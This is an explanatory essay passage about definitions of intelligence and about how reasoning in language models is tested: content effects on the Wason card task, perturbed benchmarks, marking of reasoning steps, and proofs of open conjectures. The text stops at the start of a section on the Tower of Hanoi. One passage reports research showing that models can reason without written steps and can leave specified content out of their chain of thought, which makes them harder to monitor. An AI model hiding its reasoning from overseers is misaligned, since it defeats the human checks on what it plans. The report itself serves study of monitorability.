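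Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training. Experience is the amount of relevant information the system receives during training that is new to it. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the final solution the system still has to work out, given what it started with and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero if that program is already good enough for the test.

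If two systems both start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, but one needs 0.3 units of experience and the other needs 0.8, they receive different scores. The first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, although a test of final performance would rate them equal.

Under Chollet's definition, being good at sudoku is a skill that a system can have without being intelligent. Mastering an unfamiliar kind of puzzle from a few examples would be a better sign of intelligence, and this is the idea behind his ARC puzzles. Reasoning is harder to classify because it can also be part of acquiring a skill, the process Chollet wants to measure. For example, someone might use reasoning to work out the rules of an unfamiliar card game after watching two rounds. Chollet writes that his definition includes fluid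 intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems.

Chollet also differs from Legg and Hutter on simplicity, arguing that preparing for an uncertain future can require a more complicated program. In his example, two points on a line are labelled, −0.75 as "false" and 0.15 as "true". One of the simplest rules that fit is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true", that rule fails, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. Bennett writes that Chollet, Legg and Hutter all equate simplicity with generality, which is a fair description of Legg and Hutter but not of Chollet. Bennett is right, though, that both measures rely on the lengths of programs, so Chollet's formula has the same problem with exact calculation as Legg and Hutter's.

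Chollet anticipated several objections in his 2019 paper, including that intelligence is more than efficient learning. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. Chollet had already written that he was not proposing the one true definition and wanted a useful guide for research. That reply is reasonable, but if the definition covers only part of what people mean by intelligence, a low score doesn't show that a system is unintelligent in the ordinary sense.

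Another objection concerns systems that have finished learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes what a system has already acquired from how efficiently it is acquiring more. A system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero at that moment, but its intelligence isn't necessarily zero. Chollet would answer that the finished program has only skill, and that the intelligence belongs to the process that produced it. This answer works well for a chess program but sounds odder for a program that can diagnose thousands of diseases and explain its conclusions, though Chollet could point out that an experienced doctor, unlike the program, can still learn.

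Other critics want to measure more than efficiency with information. Chollet agrees that a measure could include computing power, time, energy and risk, but considers efficiency with information the most useful one for AI research at present. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes an extended formula that divides the skill gained by a combined measure of the data, energy, development and time used, then multiplies the result by how well the system keeps itself going. It also criticises benchmarks for giving a system its tasks in advance, whereas an animal has to find out for itself what its problems are. Chollet's framework does not cover this ability to find problems, because it starts from a given range of tasks.

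The choice of tasks is also open to dispute. Chollet accepts that it is subjective and says a measure of human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. Legg and Hutter were trying to avoid this dependence on people.

### Adaptation with limited knowledge and resources

Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings with insufficient knowledge and resources. He describes this insufficiency through three conditions: the system has a fixed capacity, new tasks can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and the tasks can be about anything.

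Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to prepare for the future, whether or not the preparation succeeds. A farmer who chooses crops using thirty years of weather records is adapting, even if this year's weather ruins the harvest. Wang considers a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or an ordinary computer program, the opposite of intelligence. By this definition, a program that sorts a million names perfectly has no intelligence, because the experience does not change how it sorts the next million.

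Wang built the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) on this principle. In it, reasoning, learning and planning are aspects of a single process. He compares them to Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, which looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. On this view, a system doesn't need a separate component for each trait. Judgement under uncertainty is the normal case, because the system never knows enough to be sure of any conclusion about the future.

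In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) distinguishes a system's problem-solving ability at a given moment from the rate at which that ability improves, and considers the rate closer to what people mean by intelligence. On this view, a system whose score rises from 30 to 60 in a year is a better candidate for intelligence than one that stays at 90. Wang doesn't expect to rank all systems in a single order, because the result can depend on the tasks and the environment. He also thinks no common scale makes sense for systems whose designers had very different ideas of intelligence.

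Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin reply in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, as it does when people call animals or human experts intelligent. In the example of the two systems, someone who needed help today would go to the one that scores 90, and many people would call it the more intelligent one. Rapaport (2020) objects instead, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, that Wang offers a theory of what intelligence is and not a definition of AI as a field, which leaves open whether the theory is a good one.

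Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation, and adds that it makes no sense to assess software apart from the hardware it runs on and the environment that determines whether it succeeds. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some others too. In the toy case, A succeeds only in the first environment and B only in the other two. Neither can do everything the other can, so Bennett's rule doesn't rank them, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula ranks them in an order that depends on the reference machine. Bennett's rule avoids an arbitrary ranking, but it will often give no ranking at all, since in most pairs of capable systems, each can do something the other can't.

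Bennett's account of AGI also includes these traits. He describes AGI as an artificial scientist that would have to set priorities, plan and perform useful experiments, and learn about cause and effect.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up its replies. Its makers have stored every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length, perhaps an hour. After each remark someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and returns the next line. Because it matches the whole exchange, it can ask about a daughter the person mentioned twenty minutes earlier.

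Someone who defines intelligence as a set of abilities has to decide what each ability consists of. For example, a machine that gives answers its makers worked out beforehand is reasoning if reasoning means giving answers that follow from what the other person has said, but not if it means working those answers out.

Legg and Hutter's measure would give a very low score to a lookup table that contained only conversations, for the same reason it gives one to a chess computer. A larger table could score very highly by copying an excellent agent. Rewards in any environment add up to at most 1, so an agent can expect to collect almost all of its reward within a limited number of steps, and a finite table that copied it for long enough could come arbitrarily close to its score. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence, writing, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". What matters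 to them is that the machine can solve a huge range of problems.

The machine scores close to zero on Chollet's definition because it contains the whole solution from the start and has nothing left to generalise. Wang would also deny that it is intelligent, because its table never changes. It can use Ruth's name within one conversation, but tomorrow it will start again from the same state. Bennett's verdict is less clear. He counts the tasks that a system completes, and the machine completes a great many, but he also counts energy efficiency, and a machine on this scale would do badly on that.

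Block used the machine to argue that behaviour can't be enough for intelligence. The argument has four premises:

1. The machine could exist, at least in principle.
2. It would converse as sensibly as an intelligent person.
3. It would not be intelligent.
4. If intelligent behaviour were enough for intelligence, anything that conversed as sensibly as an intelligent person would be intelligent.

It follows that intelligent behaviour is not enough. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

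The obvious objection to premise 1 is that the table would be too large to build. If a conversation has 100 points at which it can go ten ways, there are 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block can reply that he is asking what intelligence is, and that a merely conceivable machine is enough to answer that question. The objection still matters for testing real machines, because a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject can't be using a complete table and must be producing at least some of its answers in another way. Legg and Hutter mention David Dowe's proposal to add a requirement to the Turing test that the machine store its knowledge of a subject in compressed form, which a plain table would not meet.

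Premise 2 is open to doubt because the table is finite. Someone could keep talking after the hour is up, or ask about this morning's news. Block's defenders can reply that the table could be made longer, and that a person who had spent the week in a sealed room wouldn't know the news either. But that person could hear the news today and use it in a conversation next week, which the machine couldn't do. So the premise is plausible for one conversation of limited length but false for behaviour over a longer period.

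Legg and Hutter would reject premise 3 for a table that did well enough across environments, because they think a machine's inner workings are irrelevant if it performs well everywhere. Most people still feel that a lookup table isn't intelligent, which Chollet can explain by saying that the intelligence was in the people who compiled it. But this intuition may be unreliable, because nobody has experience of a table larger than the universe.

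Premise 4 is plausible only if "intelligent behaviour" means a good conversation. Someone who thinks behaviour is enough for intelligence may mean behaviour in every kind of situation, including how quickly a system responds and how it changes with experience. Wang's definition is close to this, since an observer could watch a system for a year and see whether its skills improved. Block's machine would fail this test, so it isn't a counterexample to the broader view.

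The lookup-table argument therefore shows that intelligence doesn't consist of holding a good conversation for an hour. It doesn't show that conversation is poor evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build the machine it describes. A more practical worry is that a language model, though it can't contain every conversation, may contain the answers to a particular test.

### Intelligence as what the tests test

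The psychologist Edwin Boring proposed a simpler definition in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, a 1923 *New Republic* article. The collection by Legg and Hutter gives it as "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." Boring offered this narrow definition as a starting point for discussing the tests, and later research could extend it.

For people, "what the tests test" refers to something fairly definite. According to Legg and Hutter, standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing when psychologists apply them correctly, and the results help to predict academic performance. Wang adds that people start life with similar problem-solving abilities, so someone who scores higher than others of the same age has probably learned faster. Neither point applies to computers, because developers can build or train a system for one test and leave it unable to do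 anything else.

If AI researchers took Boring's remark as a definition, no benchmark could mismeasure intelligence. Two benchmarks that ranked the same systems differently would be measuring two different intelligences, and researchers who replaced an old benchmark with a harder one would no longer be measuring the same thing. Training a system on the test questions would make it more intelligent, just as any other way of raising its score would.

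Legg and Hutter describe a similar problem with randomness. Statisticians check whether a sequence of numbers is random by running it through a set of tests. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, somebody could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed every test, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should define the concept first and accept that any test of it will be imperfect. A definition reached this way can be hard to apply. Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's own measure, whereas anyone with a test can apply Boring's definition.

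Without an agreed definition of intelligence, researchers can disagree about whether the same results show progress. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares Chollet's approach with one based on levels of performance and one based on human ability tests, and concludes that they measure three different quantities. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million extra puzzles, then freezes it so that it can't learn any more, and its score on a puzzle benchmark rises from 60 to 80. By Boring's definition, the model has become more intelligent. Someone who counts puzzle solving among the abilities that make up intelligence would want to know whether the model also does better on other puzzles, while Legg and Hutter would ask how much more it can now achieve across all environments. For Chollet, the million puzzles are experience, which counts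 against the gain in skill, so the model may be no more intelligent than before. Wang would say that the model's fixed ability has improved but that neither version is intelligent.

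## What reasoning is and how it is tested

Researchers endorse reasoning more often than any other trait on the list, and it is easy to mistake something else for it. Burnell and colleagues define it as the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles or drawing inferences. An inference is a step from premises a person already accepts to a conclusion. Four of the kinds of reasoning they distinguish cover most of what people mean by the word.

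| Kind | What the reasoner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are | Everyone on the 8:10 train reached York. Priya was on the 8:10. So Priya reached York. |
| Inductive | Generalises from particular cases | The lift has juddered at the third floor every day this month, so it will judder there tomorrow. |
| Abductive | Infers the most likely explanation | The lights, the oven clock and the fridge are all off, so there is probably a power cut. |
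| Analogical | Uses a similarity between two things to infer something unknown about one of them | The flat upstairs has the same windows and gets damp in winter, so this flat probably does too. |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. An engineer may repair the lift overnight, and the fridge may share a blown fuse with the lights.

People usually mix these kinds of reasoning. A driver whose car won't start guesses that the battery is flat, which is abduction. She then deduces that the headlights will be dim if she is right, and tries them. If the car has failed to start after every hard frost, she may conclude by induction that it won't start after the next one.

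Most tests of reasoning focus on deduction because testers can work out whether a deductive argument is valid, whereas a test of abduction requires agreement on which explanation is best. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark therefore often reflects skill in deduction only.

### Other ways to reach the same answer

Suppose that a multiple-choice test asks for 17 × 24 and offers 391, 408, 425 and 442. Someone could get to 408 in at least four ways:

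- by recall, having memorised the answer;
- by rote calculation, following the steps of long multiplication without knowing why they work;
- by matching a pattern, noticing that 7 × 4 ends in 8 and that only one option does;
- by reasoning that 24 is one less than 25, that 17 × 25 is 425, and that the answer must therefore be 17 less than 425.

A marker who sees only "408" can't tell these people apart, but giving them a different problem would help. The person who memorised the answer will be stuck on 17 × 26, and the person who looked at last digits will be stuck if two of the options end in the correct digit. Long multiplication will still work, because a reliable procedure works on every problem of its kind. It fails only when the problem needs a different procedure and the person has to work out which.

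Burnell and colleagues write that automatic pattern matching would typically not count as reasoning. This fits awkwardly with their principle that the taxonomy describes what a system can accomplish and is neutral about how. Under that principle, if two systems give the same answers to every possible problem, there are no grounds for saying that only one of them reasons. The exclusion makes more sense as a testable prediction that a system which only matches familiar patterns will fail on unfamiliar ones. Burnell and colleagues also include basic arithmetic under "mathematical reasoning", which means a pocket calculator has some reasoning ability on their list, though few people would say that it reasons.

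### The Wason card task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test of deduction in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The person taking the test has to say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

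Only a card with a D and no 3 can break the rule, so solving the problem means asking whether each card could be one.

- The D card could have some other number on the back, so it needs checking.
- The F card can't break the rule, which only concerns cards with a D.
- The 3 card can't break it either. A D on the back would fit the rule, and so would any other letter.
- The 7 card would break the rule if it had a D on the back, so it needs checking.

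The answer is D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that under 10% of people get problems like this right. Training helps to a limited extent. In one experiment, mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians got less than half of such problems right.

People do much better when a problem with the same structure is set in a familiar situation. Suppose each card stands for a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people correctly choose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond to D and 7.

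Psychologists call this a *content effect*. The subject matter of a problem changes how well people reason about it, even when the logic is the same. The effect also appears with syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compares two arguments that start from the premise that all students read. The first adds that some readers write essays and concludes that some students write essays. The second adds that some readers are professors and concludes that some students are professors.

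Both arguments are invalid because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might not include any students. People often accept the essay argument but are much less likely to accept the professor one. In a classic experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when they found the conclusion believable.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what the bar version shows. In it, people look for who is breaking a rule that everyone takes for granted, whereas in the card version they test whether a rule is true, so changing the subject also changes the question slightly. One explanation for people's success on the bar version is that they evolved a special ability to reason about social rules. Lampinen and colleagues think a more general explanation is possible, because they found similar effects in language models, which did not evolve.

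### Content effects in language models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, so that they could not have been in the models' training data, and gave them to people and to several models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Participants had to choose exactly two of the four cards, which gives a one-in-six chance of guessing correctly. Overall, people did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models generally scored higher than people and also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. On syllogisms, people and every model answered more accurately when the logically correct answer matched common belief.

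Abe and colleagues tested newer models, from 2024 and 2025, on 160 card problems. Half had rules about what someone must or must not do, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if there is blood. The other half had arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. An answer counted only if it named both correct cards and no others. These are the results for seven of the nine models, without worked examples in the prompt.

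| Model | Correct on "must" rules | Correct on arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 98.8% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

The content effect clearly persisted. But all of these models are well behind the strongest ones of December 2026, and most of them did far better on arbitrary rules than people usually do.

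The best model's mistakes were also different from people's. On arbitrary rules, gpt-oss-120b always chose the card corresponding to D and chose the one corresponding to 7 in 95% of problems. Since it got only 70% of the problems right, at least a quarter of its answers must have contained both correct cards and an unnecessary one, whereas people more often leave out the 7. Turning over extra cards would make sense to someone who took "if" to mean "if and only if", because then a 3 without a D would break the rule too.

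Abe and colleagues also tested two explanations of the usual mistake. People might choose D and 3 because they look for cases that confirm the rule, or because they choose whatever the rule mentions. If the rule changes to "if a card has a D, it does *not* have a 3", someone looking for confirmation should avoid the 3, but someone choosing what the rule mentions will still pick it, which is now correct. People still tend to pick it. The smaller gpt-oss model behaved similarly on "must" rules. It chose the second correct card 55% of the time when the rule had no "not", and 95% of the time when the second half had one, so part of its success came from matching words.

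### Questions with known answers

The simplest way to test a language model's reasoning is to ask it questions whose answers the testers know. They write or collect the questions, give each one to the model with the same instructions, extract the final answer from its reply, compare it with the correct one and report the percentage the model got right. Anybody can repeat the procedure, and a computer can mark the answers.

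The resulting percentage should be compared with what a program could score without reasoning. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and asked whether each conclusion followed. Because 84 of the arguments were invalid, a program that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 52.5%, so a score of 60% on this test is weak evidence that a model can reason.

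A model's score also depends on how it is prompted. Poddar and colleagues tried four ways of prompting each model and found that showing it four solved examples lowered average accuracy by 3.6 percentage points compared with showing none. A published score therefore describes a model's performance with a particular kind of prompt.

Testers must also ask about the ability they want to measure. Poddar and colleagues marked each reply twice, once for whether the model had judged validity correctly and once for whether its answer matched the believability of the conclusion. The models did far better on validity, and the researchers concluded that the models struggle to judge plausibility. But the researchers had asked only about validity, so the low scores don't show how well the models judge plausibility. Validity and believability agreed in just 82 of the 160 syllogisms, so a model with perfect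 logic would have scored 51% on believability.

The most serious weakness of tests with known answers is that a model may recall an answer rather than reason its way to it. If a question and its answer are on the internet, the model may have learned both.

### The same problem with something changed

Researchers can make recall less useful by altering a familiar problem. They change the names, numbers or rules of a problem that models usually get right, work out the new answer, and compare scores on the two versions. A model that learned the method should do about as well on both, while one that learned the answer should do worse on the altered version.

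Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks. One was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, which gives 100. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, was almost always right in base 10 but made many mistakes in base 9. The study included simple questions to check that the models had understood the new rules. The models often did better than chance under the new rules, which suggests that they had learned something general as well as habits specific to the usual version.

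Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned school word problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. The same model's score varied with how the blanks were filled, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. They also added irrelevant remarks to problems, which lowered scores by as much as 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

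Both studies are now outdated, since they describe models from 2023 and 2024. In a 2025 study, Poddar and colleagues made similar changes to syllogisms. They wrote three variants of each of 40 arguments, one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic agreed with belief than when it didn't, and the average gap was 10.8 points. The gap was less than 2 points for the best models and reached 46.9 for one of the weakest. So the early failure persisted in weaker models but had almost disappeared in the strongest ones of 2025, at least for short arguments.

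These gaps are not a pure measure of belief bias. Half of the 160 syllogisms contained nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues grouped their conclusions with the unbelievable ones, although nobody has a prior belief about whether, for example, all glorps are zimons. A model that called arguments invalid because they were unfamiliar would get the valid nonsense ones wrong and appear to be biased by its beliefs.

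A model may score lower on changed problems because they are harder, not because it was reciting answers to the originals. Arithmetic in base 9, for example, is harder for almost anyone who grew up with base 10. If a model's score falls from 95% to 70% while people's falls from 90% to 88%, the model probably depends on familiarity more than people do. If people's score falls from 90% to 65%, the model's drop shows only the ordinary effect of practice. Testers need human scores on both versions to tell these cases apart.

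Some researchers now build the comparison into the score. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on syllogisms that rated systems by this formula:

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the content effect is how much believability sways the system's answers. If both quantities are in percentage points, a system with 90% accuracy and no content effect scores 90, while one with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 5 scores 95 ÷ (1 + ln 6), or about 34. The formula gives much more weight to consistency than to accuracy, and a less severe penalty would rank some systems differently.

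An entry can also do well in such a competition without the language model doing the deduction. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that turns the sentences into logical formulas and passes them to Prover9, a conventional theorem-proving program, which decides whether the argument is valid. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, and by that standard this system reasons well about syllogisms. Its result is much weaker evidence about whether the language model could do so alone.

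### Marking the steps as well as the answer

A right answer can come from wrong reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. A marker who reads the working will notice the faulty method. Another pupil may work through a long problem correctly but make a mistake in the last subtraction, and a test that marks only the answer gives no credit for the correct steps.

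To mark the steps, testers ask the model to write out its working. They then split the working into separate claims and check whether each one follows from what came before. They can report the share of valid steps or the position of the first mistake. Marking by hand is slow and often needs an expert. A second language model works faster but can miss mistakes that a human expert would catch. The marker also has to accept valid methods that weren't expected, since a problem like 17 × 24 can be solved in several ways.

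A model's written steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, let a reader check whether its argument is sound. They are weaker evidence of how the model found its answer. A student may solve an equation in her head, or copy the solution from a neighbour, and then write out the expected working. Similarly, if a model can find an answer without writing any steps, the steps it does write may not be how it found the answer.

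Models can increasingly reason without writing out their working. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by having models answer mathematics problems directly. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how long a student would need, not how long the models took.

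The same research found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although doing this over tens of thousands of words is still difficult. Because the models were following instructions, the result doesn't show how often their ordinary explanations leave something out. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such results mainly as a safety problem, because people read a model's reasoning to check what it is planning. The results also mean that marking a model's written steps is a less informative way to test its actual reasoning.

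Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction after initial training and to some changes in model design, and developers have strong reasons to pursue both. Anyone who thinks that a system reasons only if it works through a problem step by step will then find it harder to tell from a model's output whether it is reasoning.

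Researchers can also look inside the model. Højer and colleagues point out that this could show whether a model follows the correct steps or relies on shallow shortcuts, if researchers know what those steps are. The correct steps are known for syllogisms, and in 2025 Kim, Valentino and Freitas traced the parts of several language models that are active when the models judge a syllogism. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* summarises their results as showing that the models had learned mechanisms for reasoning that don't depend on the content, but that these were entangled with the models' knowledge of the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* describes the mechanism as having three stages, which include suppressing the term that the two premises share, as a syllogism requires. For example, the shared term in "all birds have feathers, robins are birds, so robins have feathers" is "birds".

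### Whether language models only match patterns

Many people have concluded from failures on changed problems that language models don't reason at all. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Language models do worse when the subject, wording or numbers of a problem change and its logic stays the same.
2. A system that followed the logic of the problem would not do worse.
3. So language models don't follow the logic, and only match problems to patterns in their training text.
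4. Matching patterns is not reasoning.
5. So language models don't reason.

Premise 1 is true of many models, but to very different degrees. In 2025, the effect of belief on how models judged syllogisms ranged from almost nothing to 46.9 points. An argument from the failures of particular models can't support a conclusion about all models, and it weakens as those failures become rarer.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that critics who doubt whether models are "actually reasoning" assume that reasoning must be a purely formal process, unaffected by meaning. People also fail that standard, because meaning affects how they reason. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be an ability that both people and models have to some degree, and use more successfully on some subjects than on others.

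A critic could answer that people who fail the card task are not reasoning at that moment either. This is consistent, but it weakens the critic's argument. Mathematicians get most arbitrary card problems wrong, yet nobody concludes that they can't reason. Their failures show that they didn't use the ability, or used it badly. A language model's failures could be interpreted the same way.

The critic's better reply is that similar mistakes don't prove a similar process. A pupil who copies from a classmate makes the classmate's mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that models may have picked up some content effects by imitating human errors in their training text. They also suggest that models and people may both rely on belief because it usually helps. Most arguments are about ordinary things, and a conclusion that contradicts common knowledge is often wrong.

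Line 3 does not follow from the two premises, even if both are true. They would show that something besides logic affects the answers, but logic could affect them too. The mechanism that Kim and colleagues found is evidence that both do.

Whether premise 4 is true depends on what "pattern" means. If it means surface features, such as the last digit of a number or the words in a rule, then matching patterns is not reasoning. But "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is also a pattern, and a logician who recognises it in an argument about tax law is both matching a pattern and reasoning. Premise 4 is therefore true only in the narrow sense of "pattern". The argument then requires evidence that models match only surface features, which the failures on changed problems don't provide.

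### Proofs that nobody had written before

Open problems in mathematics can test the claim that models can only reproduce what they have seen, because there is no known solution for a model to remember. However, experts can take months to check an unfamiliar proof. Proof-checking languages such as Lean automate this check. The prover writes every definition and step in a precise form, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

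In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. There is a version of the proof in Lean.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved a month later, is easier to picture. It concerns polytopes, flat-sided shapes such as cubes and their counterparts in higher dimensions. An ant walking along the edges of a cube can get from any corner to any other in at most three steps, which is the cube's six faces minus its three dimensions. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch asked whether the number of faces minus the number of dimensions is always enough steps. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture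 is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its walk was only about 5% longer than Hirsch's limit. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the two numbers, such as their product or the cube of that product, is always enough.

A model could not have copied the answer to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, or even a settled expert opinion about what the answer would be. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that he ran an online collaboration in 2010 that tried and failed to prove or disprove it. According to Huiberts, experts had also disagreed about whether the conjecture was true.

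Trial and error with shapes could not have settled the question either. No single polytope can refute the conjecture, because a larger polynomial will always cover it. A disproof must establish something about infinitely many shapes, which requires a general argument. OpenAI's published argument is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*), and its proofs have passed a check in Lean.

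Someone who still thinks that models only match patterns has two main replies. One is that the parts of a proof may come from memory even if the whole does not. This does happen. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* points to a passage in one of OpenAI's mathematics papers that closely resembles part of an older paper, which OpenAI doesn't cite. But human mathematicians also build proofs from techniques they learned from others. Much of mathematical deduction consists of choosing known results and combining them into a valid argument for a new conclusion.

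The other reply is that a system could produce a huge number of attempts and keep the one that the checker accepts. Blind guessing can't explain a proof of this length, because there are far too many possible texts. Guided guessing might, but something has to guide it towards steps that are likely to be valid. The amount of computation used also limits the number of attempts. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined an earlier release of 372 results that OpenAI's model obtained from about 4,000 open problems. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they say rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, the type that a search is most likely to find.

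The ability also doesn't seem to require a program built only for mathematics. When an OpenAI model earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, OpenAI said the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for the subject.

These results show that some AI systems can construct long, valid deductive arguments for conclusions nobody had reached before. If reasoning is defined by what a system can accomplish, as Burnell and colleagues mostly define it, this is very good deductive reasoning. Someone who defines it by the process inside the system can still deny that this is reasoning, but they would have to say what the process lacks. They can no longer answer that the system only recalls what it has seen.

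Whether the models understand their proofs is a separate question. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that a paper by an OpenAI model spends many words on routine preparation and then introduces its central idea without emphasis. The accompanying Lean proof didn't help him understand the result. A human author who had found that idea would probably have drawn attention to it. But his complaint is about how the model explains its work, and many mathematicians who reason very well explain theirs badly.

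### Everyday and causal reasoning

Success at proofs is weaker evidence about reasoning outside mathematics. In a formal proof, the axioms and rules are fixed, and adding a premise never undoes a valid conclusion. In everyday reasoning, someone who finds a bakery locked at three on a Tuesday concludes that it has closed for the day, then drops that conclusion on seeing a note that says "back in five minutes". The hard part is often deciding which facts matter, as it was with Oliver's small kiwis, and Lean can't check whether someone has done that well.

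Finding a proof takes more than deduction. A mathematician also has to guess which intermediate results might be true and notice when a problem resembles one from another field, which requires something like induction and analogy. A system that finds difficult proofs must have some version of these skills for mathematics, but it might not be able to use them on other problems, such as deciding what happened when a tenant and a landlord give different accounts of a broken window.

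People don't transfer the skill perfectly either. The mathematicians who did badly on the card task could prove theorems but still made mistakes with an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers. The models that showed content effects in the 2025 and 2026 studies were not the ones that produced the proofs, so the strongest systems may be free of such effects, or they may share the mathematicians' weakness.

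Causal reasoning requires more than deduction from observed data. Suppose a shop finds that its app users spend twice as much as other customers, and the owner wants to know whether giving everyone the app would increase sales. The app might lead people to spend more, or people might install it because they already shop there often. Both explanations fit the figures, so the owner needs assumptions about what causes what, or an experiment that gives the app to a random half of new customers.

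Burnell and colleagues put causal reasoning under problem solving, so a benchmark that covers only their reasoning category could omit it. Causal reasoning is harder to test than deduction because the correct answer usually has to be found by observation or experiment. Researchers could ask a system to predict the results of several hundred experiments like the one with the app, and compare its predictions with those of people who know the business. The experiments would have to be unpublished when the system was trained, since otherwise it might reproduce results from its training data.

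## What puzzle solving is and how it is tested

Puzzle solving overlaps with reasoning, since a solver must work out what follows from each move. It also involves search, because many moves are possible and most do not help.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, described this search in terms that researchers still use. A problem has a start state, a set of permitted moves and a goal. Its *problem space* contains every state the solver can reach from the start through permitted moves. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and sliding one tile into the gap is a move. Solving the puzzle means finding a path from the start to the goal, preferably without examining most of the space.

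### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of disks on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to get the whole stack to peg C, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the shortest solution takes seven moves:

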